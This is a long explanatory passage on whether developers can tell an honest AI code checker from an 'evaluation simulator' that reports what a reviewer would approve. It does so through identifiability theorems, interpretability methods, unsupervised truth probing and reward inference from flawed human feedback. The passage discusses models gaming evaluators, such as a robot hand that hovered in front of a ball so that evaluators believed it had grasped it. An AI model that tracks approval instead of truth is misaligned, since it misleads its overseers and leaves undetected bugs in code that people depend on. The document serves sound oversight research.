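The learner has one ordinary dataset and several filtered ones. Each filter favors observations in which one or more concepts are close to chosen values, with some Gaussian noise. The learner doesn't need to know which concepts each filter used. If the filters vary enough, n + 2 datasets are typically enough to identify n concepts, up to their order, scale and a constant shift. Five concepts need about seven datasets, even if there are 1,000 hidden variables. The approach of Khemakhem and colleagues would need 2n + 1 datasets in this setting, and many other theorems require about as many datasets as there are hidden variables.

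Two concepts, Y and H, would need four datasets:

- ordinary code;
- code selected for a high value of Y;
- code selected for a high value of H;
- code selected for both, with different target values from those in the previous two datasets.

The targets must differ because the theorem requires that, for each concept, a difference in target values remain after the combination "second plus third minus fourth" cancels the strength of the filtering. The theorem also requires some dataset filtered by Y but not H, and another filtered by H but not Y. If the reviewer did all the filtering, every dataset would be filtered by H and this second requirement would fail.

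In simulations with two to four concepts, the recovered values closely matched the true ones, with R² between 0.94 and 0.99 (1 is a perfect match). Rajendran and colleagues also applied their ideas to truthfulness in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. They raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 25.7% to 29.5% by shifting its internal state in a direction that depended on the question. This improvement is weak evidence for the theorem, because they assumed that the model already represented truth linearly and used answers labeled true or false to find the direction.

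### What next-token prediction recovers

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The last layer turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x). Each possible next token y has its own vector g(y), and the model's prediction is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The predictions depend only on the products f(x) · g(y). Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix M, and every g(y) by the transpose of M⁻¹, leaves those products unchanged. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that when two models make identical predictions, their f(x) can differ only by an invertible linear map, provided both models use vectors of the same length and those vectors vary in every direction. Otherwise, this holds only for the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions. *Predictive Latents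 for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that a hidden state sufficient for next-token prediction is identifiable only up to an invertible map.

These results compare models with each other. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect a model's vectors to the concepts behind the text. They assume that hidden concepts c, such as topic and tense, produce both the text so far and the next token, and that the two are independent once the concepts are known. Their theorem is

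f(x) ≈ A[log p(c | x)] + b.

The bracket lists the logarithm of the probability of every possible combination of concepts given the text (the log-posterior). A is a matrix and b is a constant vector.

The proof compares pairs of tokens. The log of the ratio of their probabilities is f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), because Z(x) cancels. Under the assumptions about concepts, this log-ratio is also approximately a weighted sum of the log-posteriors plus a constant, with weights p(c | y₁) − p(c | y₀). Enough pairs give a system of linear equations for f(x).

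The theorem has five main conditions:

- **Ideal training:** the model has learned the true next-token probabilities.
- **Diversity:** if f(x) has k numbers, there are k + 1 tokens whose differences g(yⱼ) − g(y₀) are linearly independent.
- **Near-invertibility:** the text and the next token leave almost no doubt about the concepts. The most likely combination has probability 1 − ε, with ε close to 0.
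- **Small shifts:** the distribution p(c | y) differs little between those tokens. As ε shrinks, the difference must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
- **Coverage:** for a given text, switching between those tokens changes log p(c | x, y) by at most a small amount δ, which must also approach 0.

In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues described A as invertible, which would mean that the log-posteriors could be calculated from the model's vector. That required a stronger diversity condition, with at least as many independent token comparisons as combinations of concepts. They now claim only that the relation is linear. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, while f(x) might have 4,096 numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and a million columns has no inverse, so many sets of log-posteriors can produce the same vector.

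A follow-up, *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), gives conditions under which f(x) is approximately a linear mixture of the log-posteriors of individual concepts. It calls undoing the mixture "inherently ill-posed", because many different decompositions produce the same vectors. To choose among them, the researchers assume sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are active in any text.

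### A representation that mixes Y and H

The code example shows what a linear mixture leaves undetermined even when its matrix is invertible. Let u_Y be the log-odds that a program is correct, log[p(Y = 1 | x) / p(Y = 0 | x)], and let u_H be the log-odds that the reviewer would approve it. Log-odds of 3 correspond to a probability of about 95%, and −3 to about 5%. Suppose the model's representation consists of two numbers:

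r₁ = 2u_Y + u_H
r₂ = u_Y + u_H

In matrix form, r = Au, where A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so u_Y = r₁ − r₂ and u_H = 2r₂ − r₁.

| Kind of code | u_Y | u_H | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ − r₂ | 2r₂ − r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly correct | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Plainly broken | −3 | −3 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −3 |
| Hidden bug | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Odd but right | 3 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

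Both quantities are therefore present, and a simple weighted sum reads out either one. But an analyst who saw only r₁ and r₂ could just as well call r₁ − r₂ the reviewer's verdict and 2r₂ − r₁ the program's correctness. The analyst could also treat r₁ and r₂ themselves as the two concepts. For any invertible matrix T,

r = Au = (AT⁻¹)(Tu),

so Tu fits the representation as well as u does. An assumption such as sparsity might single out the right pair of directions, but it would leave their order open, and here the order decides which one is Y.

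Labels on plain code don't settle the question either. Suppose the developers look for weights p and q such that pr₁ + qr₂ gives 3 on plainly correct code and −3 on plainly broken code. Both requirements reduce to

9p + 6q = 3.

The weights (1, −1), which read out Y, and (−1, 2), which read out H, both satisfy this equation. Labeling one program with a hidden bug would rule out one of the two. If the label is the truth, then −3p = −3, so p = 1 and q = −1, and the developers have found Y. If the label comes from the reviewer who missed the bug, then −3p = 3, so p = −1 and q = 2, and they have found H.

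## The view that a model's goal can be read from its internals

Two code checkers that give the same answers on plain code may compute them differently. Developers who can read and change a model's internal computation might therefore be able to tell an honest checker from an evaluation simulator.

The two-number representation above can illustrate an ideal test. Plainly correct code has u_Y = u_H = 3, so r₁ = 9 and r₂ = 6. Suppose the developers change u_Y to −3 while the model runs and leave u_H at 3. Then (r₁, r₂) becomes (−3, 0), as it would for code with a hidden bug. An honest checker will now answer "incorrect", while an evaluation simulator will still answer "correct". The developers can therefore distinguish the two using plainly correct code, without having to find a hidden bug.

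For this to work, researchers must know which estimate is which. If they change u_H when they mean to change u_Y, an honest checker will keep its answer and look like a simulator, while a simulator will change its answer and look honest. The rest of the network must also handle the artificial state as it would a natural one.

### What each method measures

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as Y, from the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses that information. Even an evaluation simulator might compute a good estimate of Y that has no effect on its answers.

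A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Its training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where x is the list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, f gives the strength of each feature, and S penalizes using many features at once. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

In circuit analysis, researchers look for a small part of the network that produces a behavior. Their main tool is activation patching, which means replacing some activations with their values from another input and measuring how the output changes. In causal abstraction, they start with a proposed algorithm and search for the parts of the network that correspond to its variables. They copy a variable's value from one input to another, both in the algorithm and in the network, and measure how often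 the two outputs match, a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the assumptions each method needs to support a causal claim. The table adapts those assumptions to the code checker.

| Method | What researchers measure | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | How well a classifier predicts Y, and whether removing that information changes the answer | The labels separate Y from H. The information is in one place, and removing it leaves none behind |
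| Sparse autoencoder | How well the features rebuild the activations, and what happens when researchers strengthen one | The features match the model's own concepts, one for one, and none are missing |
| Circuit analysis | Whether the circuit reproduces the behavior, and how patching changes it | The circuit includes every pathway that matters, and patching doesn't switch on an unused one |
| Causal abstraction | How often the algorithm and the network agree after a swap | The match is real, and not something that a flexible search could find in almost any network |

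Inferring the model's goal also requires assuming that the mechanism stays the same on other inputs. A complete account of how the checker handles plain code is not enough to identify its goal if the checker handles hidden bugs differently.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether only one explanation meets the usual standards, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

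They searched from the network to an algorithm, and from an algorithm to the network. In the first search, they ran every possible circuit on its own and tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in the circuits that computed XOR perfectly. In the second, they took a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

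| Question | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| Does only one circuit reproduce the behavior? | No, 85 do so perfectly |
| Does each circuit have one interpretation? | No, the average is 535.8, or 45,543 in total |
| Does only one algorithm match the network? | No, both of the formulas they tried match perfectly |
| Does an algorithm match in only one place? | No, the two formulas match in 159 different ways |

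Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers had to leave out the denser circuits.

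Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope for large models, which have to do many things with the same neurons. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of these explanations barely differ. In one circuit, the last neuron receives two signals, P ("the inputs are equal") and Q ("the inputs are not both 1"). One interpretation is that the neuron computes "not P", and another is that it computes "Q and not P". Whenever P is false, exactly one input is 1, so Q is true and both rules give the same answer. They would disagree only if someone forced P and Q to be false together. "Report Y" and "report H" likewise agree on plain code, and an intervention could create a case where they differ.

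### Whether uniqueness matters, and what could restore it

The test from Skalse and colleagues applies here too. If the developers only want to know whether the checker reports Y or H, finding a thousand circuits would do no harm if they all implied the same answer. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the model. For oversight, however, it would have to predict the model's behavior in untested situations, where explanations that fit equally well may make different predictions.

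Méloux and colleagues consider several ways to narrow the set of possible explanations. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one, and they doubt that a single extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. A stricter version of causal abstraction would have to account for every internal state, including the parts that the explanation leaves out. Researchers could also require several independent kinds of evidence.

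*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the right remedy depends on why there are so many explanations. If many classifiers or feature dictionaries fit the same activations, researchers can restrict which ones they allow. If the network itself has several pathways that each produce the behavior, such restrictions may not help, and researchers need more varied interventions.

Suppose either of two identical pathways can turn on an output, and both are normally active. One explanation includes only the left pathway and another includes only the right. Both reproduce the behavior, and they are equally simple. But if researchers switch off either pathway alone, the output stays on, which contradicts the explanation that includes only that pathway. Only the explanation that either pathway is enough fits both results.

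*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* expresses this as a statistical problem. Let q be a question about the network, such as what it would output if a certain neuron were off. An explanation e has an average error of

L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The network's explanation is identifiable if only one e minimizes L, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the variables. Dropping questions can never reduce the number of perfect explanations. For the code checker, the set of questions must therefore include what happens when Y and H differ inside the network. If several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

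It also recommends repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. In its example, a probe for whether film reviews were positive did better than chance on an untrained language model. If a probe for Y did as well on a random network as on the trained checker, it would not show anything about what the checker had learned.

### Circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat the search under different conditions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in a sequence, using five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and varying how common the words were. The circuits had different connections but seemed to do the same computation. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits'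 performance.

This result favors the view that internals can be informative, because the ambiguity was mostly harmless. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests correctly found two mechanisms.

By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The two papers varied different things, so both results could be right. Two analysts studying the same code checker might then disagree about its mechanism without either making a mistake.

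To identify a goal, a circuit would need to be both specific to a task and consistent from input to input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent but largely the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent.

A group of neurons can also pass the usual causal tests without representing what it seems to represent. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with values from questions about other capitals barely changed the model's preference. The neurons supplied a nearly constant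 signal that the model needed, and there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city. Similarly, neurons whose removal made the code checker approve broken programs might not represent correctness.

Yavuz then studied two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate step is "Simba" and whose answer is "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character made the model answer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question in three models. The full group switched the model's preference on 10, 10 and 8 questions, respectively. On 3, 7 and 7 of those questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it.

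### Features that depend on the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders might avoid some of these problems if their features were the model's own basic concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested this by training autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2. In an autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in one with 768. Adding these features to the smaller autoencoder made it reconstruct the activations more accurately, so it had been missing real information.

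Larger dictionaries added combinations of simpler features as well as features that had been missing. Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the features of a large dictionary and found that many split into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The penalty on active features explains why such combinations arise. A dictionary of six features can describe three colors and three shapes, with two features active for a blue square. A dictionary of nine features can have one for each combination, so only one is active. Both describe the same objects, but the second incurs a smaller penalty.

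The same pressure could merge Y and H. On plainly correct code, separate features for "correct" and "the reviewer would approve" would both be active, while a single feature would do the same job with a lower penalty. If the autoencoder's training text contained little code on which Y and H differ, its dictionary might have no separate feature for either.

Results can also depend on the random initialization. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the initialization, and found that just 30% of the features reappeared. Leask and colleagues, however, found close matches for 94% of features between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. The type of autoencoder may explain part of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose found some types more stable than others.

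Unstable features may matter less than one would expect from these numbers. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stable features carry most of the information the model uses for its predictions. The unstable ones respond mainly to rare details of wording. They also tend to lie within the same region of the activation space from one run to the next, even though the individual directions change. Developers might therefore reliably find a region that contains both Y and H without knowing which direction in it is Y.

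### Assumptions that papers leave out

Lin and Liu argue that researchers often report a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces a behavior, as if it established the cause. They summarize their objection as "Validation is not identification." They want any paper that makes a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if they were false.

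To show that this is rare, they examined 10 well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of these assumptions. Five treated a score as evidence of a cause without separating the two ideas, three separated them partly, and two, both critiques of existing methods, separated them clearly.

A second audit, covering 30 papers, again found none with a section on assumptions. It counted between 19 and 26 that gave a score instead of an argument, depending on how strictly Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders.

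These figures are only rough evidence about the field. Lin and Liu chose the first 10 papers by hand, and one person coded them. The coders in the second audit saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and year. An abstract would rarely mention a section on assumptions, so finding none in 30 abstracts is weak evidence about the papers themselves. The two coders agreed on how much a paper disclosed for only 57% of papers. Lin and Liu acknowledge these limits and rely mainly on their logical argument, which doesn't depend on how many papers make the mistake.

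### Searching for truth without labels

As the two-number example showed, labels on plain code can't settle whether a probe has found Y or H. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and three coauthors, proposes a way to do without labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, the researchers make two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". They adjust the activations to remove the average difference between the two endings, then train a probe p to minimize

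[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second pushes one of them toward zero, so the probe can't just make the first term zero by outputting 0.5 for everything. The hope was that few features other than truth would pass this test.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can pass it. Let h be such a property, with a value of 0 or 1 for each question. Set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

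- the first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0;
- the second term is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because one of the two is always 0.

A second theorem uses a version of the formula that treats "Yes" and "No" symmetrically. It shows that any probe can be turned into one that reports an arbitrary property and has exactly the same score. That property could be whether the code is correct, whether the reviewer would approve it, or whether the file name starts with a vowel.

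The theorems don't show that a trained probe will find the wrong property, or even that a simple probe can express every property, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the probes learned to detect which word had been added, and on average they did no better than chance at classifying the reviews.

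In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her a randomly chosen opinion. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have only checked whether her word matched the word at the end of the text, rather than representing her opinion.

In another test, examples in the prompt showed that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies, but the prompt didn't include her answer to the final question. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's answers to questions about companies, although the probes differed only in their random start. Contrast-consistent search also made much the same predictions as a standard method that ignores negation and looks for the direction in which the activations vary most. This suggests that the search finds whatever feature is most prominent.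 *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise points out that the original method implicitly assumed that knowledge would be the most prominent feature left once the "Yes" and "No" endings were accounted for.

Researchers could add more rules of logic, but a reviewer's beliefs may satisfy those too. "The reviewer would approve this code" and "the reviewer would reject it" are as consistent as "this code is correct" and "this code is broken". Extra rules would expose H only where the reviewer's beliefs contradict one another. Burns has suggested that only a few features would pass such tests, so people could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues think many would pass, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

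They don't think labels fully solve the problem either. People can label what they believe to be true, but nobody has a well-defined way to label what a model knows, and accurate labels are hardest to get when the model knows more than the people do.

### Concepts that change behavior one at a time

Other assumptions can at least separate concepts that a model has mixed together. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look for the concepts that have to change before the model's behavior changes. In their example, a language model is asked whether the person described in a short biography earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for highly paid occupations and no for badly paid ones. For occupations in the middle, it answers yes more often for men than for women. The model's behavior therefore falls into four groups, which depend on two concepts, occupation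 and gender.

The method makes two assumptions about the hidden concepts z:

- The probability of each behavior c is proportional to exp(w_c · z), where w_c is a list of weights.
- For every concept, there are two groups of behavior such that changing that concept alone is necessary and sometimes sufficient to move an example from one group to the other.

In the example, changing only gender can move an accountant between the two middle groups, and changing only occupation can move someone from the highest group to the lowest. The first assumption alone lets the method recover the concepts up to a linear mixture plus a constant. Adding the second leaves only the concepts' order and scale unknown.

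The code checker's representation shows why the second assumption helps. If u_H changes by 6 and u_Y stays the same, r₁ and r₂ both change by 6. An analyst who treated r₁ and r₂ as the concepts would count two changes instead of one, so the assumption favors u_Y and u_H as the axes.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, using real biographies. They measured whether each learned axis captured only one concept, with 1 as a perfect score. Their method scored 0.86. A version without the second assumption scored 0.05, and the best pair of sparse autoencoder features scored 0.49, or 0.76 when the researchers used the true concepts to choose the pair. But the researchers generated the answers about salary so that both assumptions would hold, and the sparse autoencoders had not been trained for this task.

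Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to Llama's own refusals of harmful requests, where the true concepts are unknown. The two axes seemed to correspond to how harmful a request was and what it was about. They concede that it is hard to verify whether real behavior changes in such a simple way.

The method needs behavior that depends on each concept separately, which a code checker may not provide. An honest checker's answers depend only on Y, and a simulator's depend only on H. Either way, the method would find one axis, with approved programs at one end and rejected programs at the other, and the developers would still have to find out whether it represented Y or H. A few planted bugs of a kind the reviewer misses might be enough to tell, as long as the checker can recognize them and handles them as it would natural ones.

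## Whether learning can correct for errors by the human judge

All of these schemes rely on human verdicts, even if only to label a few examples for a probe. A reviewer's missed bugs would matter less if the developers could infer the reviewer's goal from the verdicts. Friedl and colleagues prove that predictable mistakes lead to evaluation simulators, but their proof concerns training that treats the verdicts as correct, so it does not rule out this kind of inference.

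### Telling mistakes from preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behavior alone does not separate what people want from the mistakes they make. They describe a person by two things. A reward function R represents what the person wants, and a planner p turns those wants into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases. If π is the person's behavior, a pair fits when

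p(R) = π.

Any reward function R is compatible with the person's policy π, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. More data can't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Amin and Singh studied a different ambiguity, which an observer can largely resolve by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

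The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and find that some absurd pairs do very well:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner is a record of what the person does.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always picks the best action.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action.

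Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, so it cannot be much shorter than π. Each absurd pair consists of π and a few short instructions, so it is close to the minimum length. A sensible pair has a mirror image that reverses both the reward function and the planner. This mirror image describes someone who wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it. It is only slightly longer than the original pair.

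They also argue that a sensible pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each bias precisely. In one experiment that they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the mirror image is enough to prevent a preference for simplicity from identifying the reward function. (All of this assumes a programming language in which reversing a function, for example, takes only a short program.)

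Suppose the reviewer approves a program with a hidden bug. At least three explanations fit this verdict and all the others:

| What the reviewer wants | How well the reviewer judges code | Goal for the code checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Overlooks some bugs | Report Y |
| Whatever code the reviewer approves | Perfectly | Report H |
| Broken code | Gets most verdicts backwards | Report the opposite of Y |

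The earlier simplicity argument was that "report Y" is shorter than "report H", because H is Y plus a list of the reviewer's mistakes. This favors "report Y" if training ignores the mistakes. But an explanation of every verdict has to include the list, either as a description of the reviewer's skill, which makes the goal "report Y", or as a description of what the reviewer wants, which makes the goal "report H". Both explanations have about the same total length.

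People routinely infer one another's preferences despite all this. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior. A learner can't get these assumptions from observation alone, so someone has to build them in.

Examining how the person's brain reaches a decision might help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confident play as a sign that he will beat her. How she decides would show which is true, because in the first case she estimates her chances from the cards and in the second from Bob's behavior. But an observer would have to know which part of her brain represents "chance of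 winning". Developers who read a code checker's internals face the same difficulty when they try to distinguish its estimate of Y from its prediction of H.

The code checker's developers can discover that some of the reviewer's verdicts were mistakes, because a crash or a mathematical proof provides evidence about Y that doesn't depend on the reviewer. There is no comparable evidence for questions about what is worth wanting.

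### When the model of the reviewer is slightly wrong

Even if developers state their assumptions as a model of how the reviewer's goals lead to verdicts, that model will contain errors. Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, has examined how such errors affect the inferred reward function.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumed model f and the true one g. The person's true reward function is R*, so the learner observes g(R*). It looks for a reward function that would explain this behavior if f were right, and settles on some R′ with

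f(R′) = g(R*).

The error is harmless if R′ is always equivalent to R*, for example because both rank every course of action in the same order. Provided that f would give an equivalent answer when it is right, Skalse and Abate prove that the harmless errors are exactly those of the form

g(R) = f(t(R)),

where t replaces each reward function with an equivalent one. In other words, the real person must behave just as the assumed kind of person would if that person had an equivalent goal.

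Misjudging how noisy the reviewer is can meet this condition. If the reviewer's choices are only half as sensitive to quality as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, every inferred difference in reward is half its true size, but the ranking is still right. By contrast, a reviewer who can't see memory errors makes the same choices as a perfect reviewer who doesn't mind them, so a learner that assumes perfect judgment will infer the wrong goal.

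*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how large the resulting errors can be. Its first theorem shows that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a squared error in the inferred reward that is more than half the largest possible. The proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model only in a tiny range around each action in the dataset. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave this way.

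Their second theorem excludes such cases by requiring strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for an option never makes a person turn away from it. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The error in the human model is the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between real and predicted actions, averaged over the situations that the person encounters. If c = 0.5, for example, an average divergence of 0.01 limits the expected squared error to 0.04.

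They tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers made its model of the players more accurate, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the estimate.

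This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number. Hong and colleagues also assume that a perfect human model would leave a single best reward function, which excludes ties like the one between Y and H. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to this assumption and to the use of squared distance. Suppose two programs are worth 0.01 and 0 under one reward function, and 0 and 0.01 under another. The two functions are very close by that measure but prefer different programs. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies alike, and conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

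### Modeling what the reviewer believed

Some mistakes happen because the evaluator has a false belief about what the AI did. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, and evaluators who watched a video believed that it had succeeded. If the developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have credited the approval to grasping the ball instead of to hovering in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea mathematically.

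They assume that people judge behavior by its features, such as whether a program's tests pass. Each feature has a true strength, λ, and a strength that the reviewer believes it has, ε. The reviewer also attaches a value r to each feature. With two features,

true value = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂
feedback = ε₁r₁ + ε₂r₂.

The values r are the same in both lines, so a reviewer can be wrong about a program and still have consistent preferences. The developers know the feedback, the true strengths and the believed strengths, and have to work out the values from these.

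Let the features be "tests pass" and "code is correct". Suppose the reviewer always believes that both are present or that both are absent, and gives a score of 5 when both seem present and 0 when neither does. The feedback then fixes only the sum of the two values, r₁ + r₂ = 5. Many pairs of values satisfy this, and they disagree about a program that passes its tests but has a hidden bug:

| Value of passing tests | Value of correctness | Score when both seem present | True value with a hidden bug |
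|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | −5 | 5 | 10 |

According to the last row, the reviewer actually prefers a program with a bug.

Now suppose that the reviewer once notices a bug in a program that passes its tests, and gives the program a 0. The believed strengths are 1 and 0, so r₁ = 0 and therefore r₂ = 5. One noticed bug, even an obvious one, is enough to remove the ambiguity. The reviewer still gives a 5 to programs with bugs too subtle to notice, but the developers can calculate that these programs' true value is 0.

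Lang and Forré give a general formula for what the feedback leaves undetermined. Some changes to the values r would leave all the feedback the same. The ambiguity is the set of effects these changes would have on the true values of possible behaviors. In the example, raising r₁ by any amount and lowering r₂ by the same amount leaves the feedback unchanged but raises the value of a program with a hidden bug.

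A belief model is complete if the ambiguity is zero. This holds whenever the true feature strengths of every possible behavior are a weighted sum of strengths that the reviewer believed at some point. The original feedback did not meet this condition, because the strengths (1, 0) are not a multiple of (1, 1). Prior knowledge can also make a model complete. If the developers knew that nobody values passing tests for its own sake, they could set r₁ = 0 without further feedback.

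Lang and Forré's example uses four features of code: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator sees four pieces of code and misses the only vulnerability, so the feedback is compatible with a reward for adding vulnerabilities. Adding a fifth piece whose vulnerability the evaluator notices is enough to recover the right values.

The calculation is sensitive to errors in the belief model. Suppose the reviewer misses a bug and gives a score of 5, but the developers think the reviewer noticed it. They would conclude that r₁ = 5 and r₂ = 0, meaning that the reviewer cares about tests and not about correctness. A reviewer's doubts can also be too slight to provide a strong signal. If a slightly suspicious reviewer believes that correctness is present at a strength of 0.9, the score should be 4.5. An error of 0.1 in that score would change the inferred value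 of correctness by a full point.

### Using a belief model that is only approximately known

Developers can't list every concept that a reviewer uses, so Lang and Forré let them use a different model of the reviewer, as long as it covers the true one. A model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the true one allows. If it is also complete, developers can use it to infer the true values from the feedback.

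Suppose the reviewer thinks only about the number of bugs, while the developers' model counts memory bugs and timing bugs separately. Their model covers the reviewer's, because it can give both kinds the same value. But if the reviewer sometimes notices memory bugs and never notices timing bugs, the feedback leaves the value of a timing bug ambiguous. The developers can restore completeness by assuming that the reviewer dislikes both kinds equally. A richer model is more likely to cover the reviewer's concepts, but it needs more feedback or more assumptions to be complete.

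Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a capable AI model:

1. Use the AI model's activations on a piece of code as the true feature strengths.
2. Make a second version that represents the code as the reviewer would understand it. Developers might prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version from its training.
3. Train a linear readout on the second version's activations to predict the reviewer's feedback.
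4. Apply the same readout to the original model's activations.

When code has a hidden bug, the second version should represent the code as correct, so the readout learns to associate correctness with approval. The original model should represent the same code as broken, so the code gets a low score.

Lang and Forré call step 2 the most speculative part of the proposal. A model can imitate a reviewer in its output and still internally represent a bug that the reviewer missed. The readout would then learn that the reviewer approves of code with bugs, just as in the example where the developers wrongly thought the reviewer had noticed a bug.

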